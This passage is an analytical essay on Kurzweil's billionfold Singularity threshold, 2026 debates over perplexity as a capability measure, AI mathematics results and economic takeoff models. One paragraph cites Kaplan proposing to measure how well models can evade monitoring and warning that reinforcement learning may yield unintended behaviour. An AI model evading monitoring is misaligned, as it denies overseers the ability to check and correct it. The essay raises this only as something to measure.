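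I think the deepest problem with Kurzweil's phrase is that intelligence has no true zero or fixed unit until someone chooses a scale, and the choice can turn a factor of two into a factor of a billion. Calculations per second have both, so "a billion times as many" has one meaning for them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the difficulty of measuring intelligence among the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to the singularity.

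### The dispute over perplexity

AI companies now face a practical version of this problem because they want to agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they use the loss, or equivalently perplexity, as a common measure. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in current models comes from learning to predict, or compress, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use.

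OpenAI published its models' losses on a sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent. A reader would hardly guess from those percentages alone that the later model could do original mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but the loss alone can't be used to predict which ones.

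Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. If the exponent of 0.05 applied to OpenAI's code, the slower decline would correspond to computation growing about 1.6-fold a year, and the faster one to computation growing 30- to 60-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips only tripled in 2025, so better methods, or a much larger share of OpenAI's computers, must account for most of the difference.

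The jump may have less dramatic explanations. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. That fits the timing and would make the jump partly a one-time gain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. The article expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of code.

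Comparing different companies' models is harder still. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. A common unit, such as error per letter, would fix this, but companies would still have to agree on which text to test.

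Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, and he calls the loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve. But the loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers use next to reward the model for solving problems and for behaving well.

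Kaplan illustrates the gap with an index that combines many tests of ability. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ widely in ability. Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its ability but no maximum.

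Kaplan has two further objections to using the loss as a limit. Developers could alter their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. He would also measure what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

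Kaplan has the stronger argument about measuring ability, though Pachocki never proposed using loss on its own. An index of test scores has problems too. Scoring 149 rather than 127 does not make o3 17 percent more capable, any more than a person with an IQ of 120 is 20 percent more intelligent than one with an IQ of 100. The result also depends on which tests the index includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures around the time developers introduced reasoning models, but not on a fourth, which allowed models only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools.

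METR researchers have since suggested why the loss changed course in 2026 while broad indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers. If that is right, ability depends on computation during use as well as during training, and on how well a model uses that computation. These disagreements are about programs of broadly similar design, for which developers have detailed records, whereas Kurzweil's ratio also has to cover every other kind of software and the human brain.

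### How to make the claim testable

For a single task, "a billion times" can have a clear meaning. If ten billion people each took five minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, together they would complete about 33 million multiplications a second. The general-purpose computers that Hilbert and López counted could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007. Even if each multiplication took ten instructions, those computers were about 20 billion times as fast as humanity. Machines had therefore passed the billionfold threshold for multiplication by 2007, but people did not consider this the Singularity.

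A claim about intelligence has to cover many tasks, so someone must choose them and decide how to combine the results. If machines were 20 billion times as productive as humanity at multiplication and equal to it at nine other tasks, the ordinary average of the ten ratios would be about 2 billion. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios together and takes the tenth root, would be about 11. Both are legitimate averages, so a forecaster who chose between them after seeing the results could declare the billionfold prediction either right or wrong.

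A testable version of Kurzweil's forecast would name the tasks and the method of averaging in advance, and set a standard of quality so that large amounts of poor work did not count. It might then predict that in 2045 machines will do as much of this work in a day as everyone alive in 2005 could have done in a billion days, or about 2.7 million years. For translation or routine programming, researchers could fairly estimate the human total by timing a sample of people and multiplying, because such work divides easily among many workers. The multiplication would be meaningless for proving a particular hard theorem, since nobody knows whether humanity would need ten years, a thousand or forever.

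## Would passing the threshold mark a change in the world?

Kurzweil expects a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" when machine intelligence exceeds that of all human brains a billionfold. This threshold is a good marker for the date of the transformation only if a billionfold excess would be enough to cause it and a much smaller excess would not.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil's argument does not rule out a Singularity when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence by less than a billionfold. Kurzweil expects the machines built in a single year to match all human brains combined by the early 2030s. His only reason for not dating the Singularity to that period is that parity would not expand our intelligence enough.

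Kurzweil has a point that machines matching human brainpower would not in itself be the Singularity. The world's population doubled from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022, which roughly doubled total human brainpower, and nobody calls that the Singularity. But that doubling took 48 years. On Kurzweil's timetable, capacity doubles about every six months after parity, so the machines built two years later would have about 16 times the capacity of all human brains, and those built five years later about a thousand times. The ratio would grow tenfold about every twenty months, and he does not explain what would happen at a billion times human capacity that could not happen at a thousand or a million times.

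### The billion as a latest possible date

AI Impacts also suggests the best defense of the number, that it might serve as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. A factor of a billion leaves room for large errors. If matching a brain takes 10^19 cps instead of 10^16, the ratio falls to a million. If 99 percent of machine capacity also sits idle, it falls to ten thousand. If the software then needs a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the machines can still do ten times the work of humanity.

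Using the number this way is sensible, but it changes the prediction. A transformation in 2031 would fit "by 2045" but not "in 2045". The bound also moves later if computing falls behind schedule, and even at the recent growth rate of AI chips it would be about 2057. Most importantly, the bound holds only if enough computation eventually brings about a transformation, regardless of what people do with it.

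### What AI did in 2026 with far less

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved a famous problem, open for roughly 90 years, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced the proof, which shows that a smooth flow can develop a mathematical singularity within a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, and a computer check of the proof took another 17 hours, according to company figures that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a post of the same title.

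These figures allow a rough comparison with Kurzweil's threshold. A language model performs about two operations per token for each connection it uses. OpenAI has not published the size of its model, but if it used a trillion connections per token, the agents performed about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, or 8 × 10^17 a second. By Kurzweil's estimate, that is the capacity of about 80 human brains. Multiplying this by a hundred should cover the text the agents read, unused chip capacity and error in the assumed model size. The result is 8,000 brains, less than a quadrillionth of the billionfold threshold.

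OpenAI needed much less computation for most of the results it released a month later. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate this at one to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. With the same generous allowances, 20 million tokens equal less than five days of one brain's computation.

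The model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, and the model had completely solved about 234 of those, or 63 percent. But these solutions covered most areas of mathematics, and people had often worked on the problems for years.

Neither calculation includes training, which may have taken far more computation than solving the problems. That amount would still be very small compared with the threshold. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Machines with a capacity of 10^35 cps could perform that many in a billionth of a second.

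In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, so the pace had risen at least sixtyfold. The post describes most mathematicians as shocked and disoriented.

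This happened while the world's AI chips had about a 2,500th of the capacity that Kurzweil assigns to all human brains, so machines could transform mathematics without matching that capacity. Kurzweil could reply that the Singularity is supposed to transform human life, not one profession. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build or test anything. But he would still need to explain why other fields require a trillion times as much computation, which his calculation does not do.

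### Forecasts that put the change before 2045

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the change has already begun. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) rejects this because AI can't yet learn while in use or make itself smarter. This objection is about self-improvement, which is much closer to Good's definition than to Kurzweil's total of machine intelligence.

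Forecasters now tend to predict when AI will gain particular abilities, too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean that an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without any AI. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

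Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so the estimate is weak support for such an early date. Lifland and colleagues have also changed their minds quickly. Only months earlier, the one who expected the fastest progress gave a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

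Other researchers expect a longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will have about a 500th of the capacity of all human brains at the end of 2027 and nearly 200 times their capacity in mid-2040. The 2040 figure is still only about a five-millionth of the billionfold threshold. So machines could surpass human experts before the chips match the capacity of all human brains if Lifland and colleagues are right, or well after if Erdil is. Both forecasts are compatible with 2045 as a latest date, but neither depends on the billionfold threshold.

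### How growth has compared with Kurzweil's expectations

A vast amount of computation might also not be enough to change the world. Kurzweil originally expected cheaper computing to speed up economic growth. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, quotes a passage from the first version of his 2001 essay that said the economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. He cut the passage from later reprints. From 2002 to 2024, US growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession.

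The 11,200-fold rise in computing per dollar that Kurzweil reports for 2005 to 2023 did not produce the economic growth he expected. In his 2024 book, he argues that economic statistics miss most of the benefit. His example is a smartphone, which is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the $3.1 million computer he used as a student but adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. He also estimates that social media is worth more than $1 trillion a year to American users, by valuing the time they spend on it at what they could have earned instead.

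He is right that free services have value, but the sum is too small to make the forecast correct. A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US output in 2020. If all of that value had appeared over fifteen years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. FAI suggests a simpler explanation, that people who already have a lot of computing power gain little from having ten times more.

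### Quiggin's two futures

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) that whether cheaper computing transforms the economy depends on what computers are used for. If they do much the same things as before at almost no cost, computing becomes a trivial part of the economy, which grows only as fast as everything else improves. If they take over more and more kinds of production, each one starts to improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example is communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to about 70 percent once people could send messages digitally. He reposted his review of Kurzweil's book in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*.

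Which future comes about depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price falls by 1 percent and people buy 1 percent more, the elasticity is one and spending stays the same. If the elasticity is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and if it is below one, they spend less.

If an economy spends 5 percent of its income on computing, and productivity rises 50 percent a year in computing and 1 percent a year in everything else, the whole economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year (5 percent of 50 plus 95 percent of 1). The table shows the same economy thirty years later, assuming a constant elasticity governs how spending shifts between computing and everything else.

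| Elasticity | Computing's share after 30 years | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 percent | 1.2 percent a year |
| 1.0 | 5 percent | 3.5 percent a year |
| 1.2 | 36 percent | 19 percent a year |
| 1.5 | 95 percent | 48 percent a year |

Computers improve by a factor of about 190,000 over the thirty years in every row, but the economy nearly stagnates in one and doubles about every four years in another. Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because growth stays near its familiar rate only if the elasticity is very close to one.

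Kurzweil's calculation implies an elasticity of exactly one, because it holds spending at $1 trillion a year while the price of computing falls a billionfold. With an elasticity of 0.9, spending would fall to about $130 billion and computing capacity would fall short of his threshold by a factor of eight. At 1.1, spending would rise to about $8 trillion, and at 1.2 to $63 trillion, around half the world's present output. The calculation he uses to date the Singularity therefore assumes that computing takes up no more of the economy at the end than at the beginning, which is odd for someone who expects machines to take over most thinking.

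In 2005, Quiggin thought the elasticity was a little above one. Recent figures suggest it is much higher. If companies spent 63 percent more on AI chips in 2025 and each dollar bought 49 percent more computing, they bought about 2.4 times as much computing as the year before, which would imply an elasticity of 2.2. But AI also became more useful that year, so companies would probably have bought more chips even at the old price. They may also have bought chips for demand that never arrives.

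Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* gives two reasons why demand might not keep rising like this. First, some services barely improve with technology, a point he takes from the economist William Baumol. A haircut takes as long as it did a century ago, so as other things get cheaper, people spend more of their income on such services. Second, many problems resemble weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponentially more computation. If each extra day of useful forecast took ten times as much computation, a billionfold increase would extend the forecast by only nine days.

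One of Quiggin's readers replied that elasticity is a symptom rather than a cause. Demand will look elastic only if computers can take over practically everything, because people would then keep finding new uses for them. This seems right, and it makes the argument a more useful criticism of Kurzweil. Whether a billionfold increase transforms the economy depends on what the machines can do for people, which the size of the increase does not determine. Quiggin did not rule out a takeoff, and he thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

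### Nordhaus's tests for a takeoff

Nordhaus based tests on similar reasoning. The first used US consumer spending in 89 categories between 1929 and 2012. On the whole, the goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending over time, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percent a year. The share spent on information goods rose instead, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand for them either.

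Growth in the table above can never exceed 50 percent a year, the rate at which computing improves. Nordhaus then considered production and showed that growth has no such limit if businesses can easily substitute computers for workers, because computers are themselves products. Once computers do nearly all the work, output is proportional to the number of computers multiplied by the quality of each. If people invest a fixed share of output in more computers and quality rises 10 percent a year, the growth rate of the number of computers also rises 10 percent a year, so that rate doubles about every seven years.

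In his simulation, the number of workers stays constant and the elasticity of substitution between computers and workers is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also grow explosively, although workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

Nordhaus defined the economic singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and looked for six signs of its approach in US data up to about 2015.

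| Sign | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Elasticity of substitution close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
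| Computers, software and similar assets make up more of all capital | A slow rise | Positive |
| Official statistics hide rapid growth | No broad speedup in industries outside information technology | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. Extending the recent trend, Nordhaus found that this would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. By his other positive test, it was more than a century away. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and kept that conclusion in the 2021 journal version.

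His tests are a good way to settle the question, but his dates are weak. He extended capital's share in a straight line, although it speeds up in his own model. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.2, computing's share rises from 5 to about 10 percent in the first ten years, and a straight line through those points reaches 21 percent after thirty years instead of 36. His data also end before companies sold any large language models, so they can't show whether the economy has changed course since.

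Nordhaus explains in an aside why the past may be a poor guide. When an airline cuts the number of pilots in a cockpit from two to one, output per pilot doubles, but when it cuts the last pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite. Decades of partial automation could therefore leave growth unchanged and still end in a sudden jump when machines can do the whole job. But that could happen at almost any level of total computation.

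### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones, which is consistent with mathematics having changed first.

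Medicine shows why more computation might not speed up progress. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients. A machine that designs it instantly cuts the total from ten years to eight, and a machine a billion times faster cuts it no further. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes at least five years. A regulator could accept other evidence, such as a very good simulation of the body, but someone would have to decide to trust it.

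Superhuman machines might speed up institutions as well. Nordhaus imagines them taking over the job of automating other work, which would remove one of the usual delays, the years businesses need to learn to use a new technology. New companies run largely by AI could also compete with old ones that refused to change. The argument from institutions is therefore strongest where people keep a legal right to decide, as in courts, elections and drug approval, and weaker in software or finance. In all these cases, Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect a gap of unknown length between a computing milestone and its effects, so even if passing the threshold guaranteed a transformation, we would not know when it would come.

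### What would show that the threshold matters

Nobody can test the billionfold claim directly for decades, but Kurzweil's reasoning can be tested sooner. He implies that matching all human brains will not be enough for a profound transformation. At the recent growth rate, the world's AI chips will reach that level around 2034. If machines have replaced most experts by then, a profound transformation did not require a billionfold excess. If machines match all human brains, and later exceed them a thousandfold, while work and growth continue much as before, it will be harder to believe that another factor of a million would be enough.

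Economic statistics could show a takeoff fairly quickly. FAI fitted a textbook model to US growth since late 2020 and calculated the range in which 99 percent of future quarters should fall if nothing fundamental has changed. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would lie well outside that range. Elon Musk expects such growth within 12 to 18 months of the start of 2026. Growth of 5 percent, which an OpenAI employee known as Roon predicts for 2027, would lie inside the range and would be little evidence of a takeoff. A single extraordinary quarter could also follow a war or an epidemic, so Nordhaus's signs would need to appear as well, particularly faster productivity growth outside the computer industry.

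The most informative evidence may come when companies can no longer increase their spending on chips so quickly. If AI progress then slows along with the growth in computing, total computing capacity will have been a reasonable guide to progress, though the level Kurzweil chose may not be significant. If better methods keep AI improving at the old pace, forecasters will have little reason to care when the world reaches 10^35 cps.
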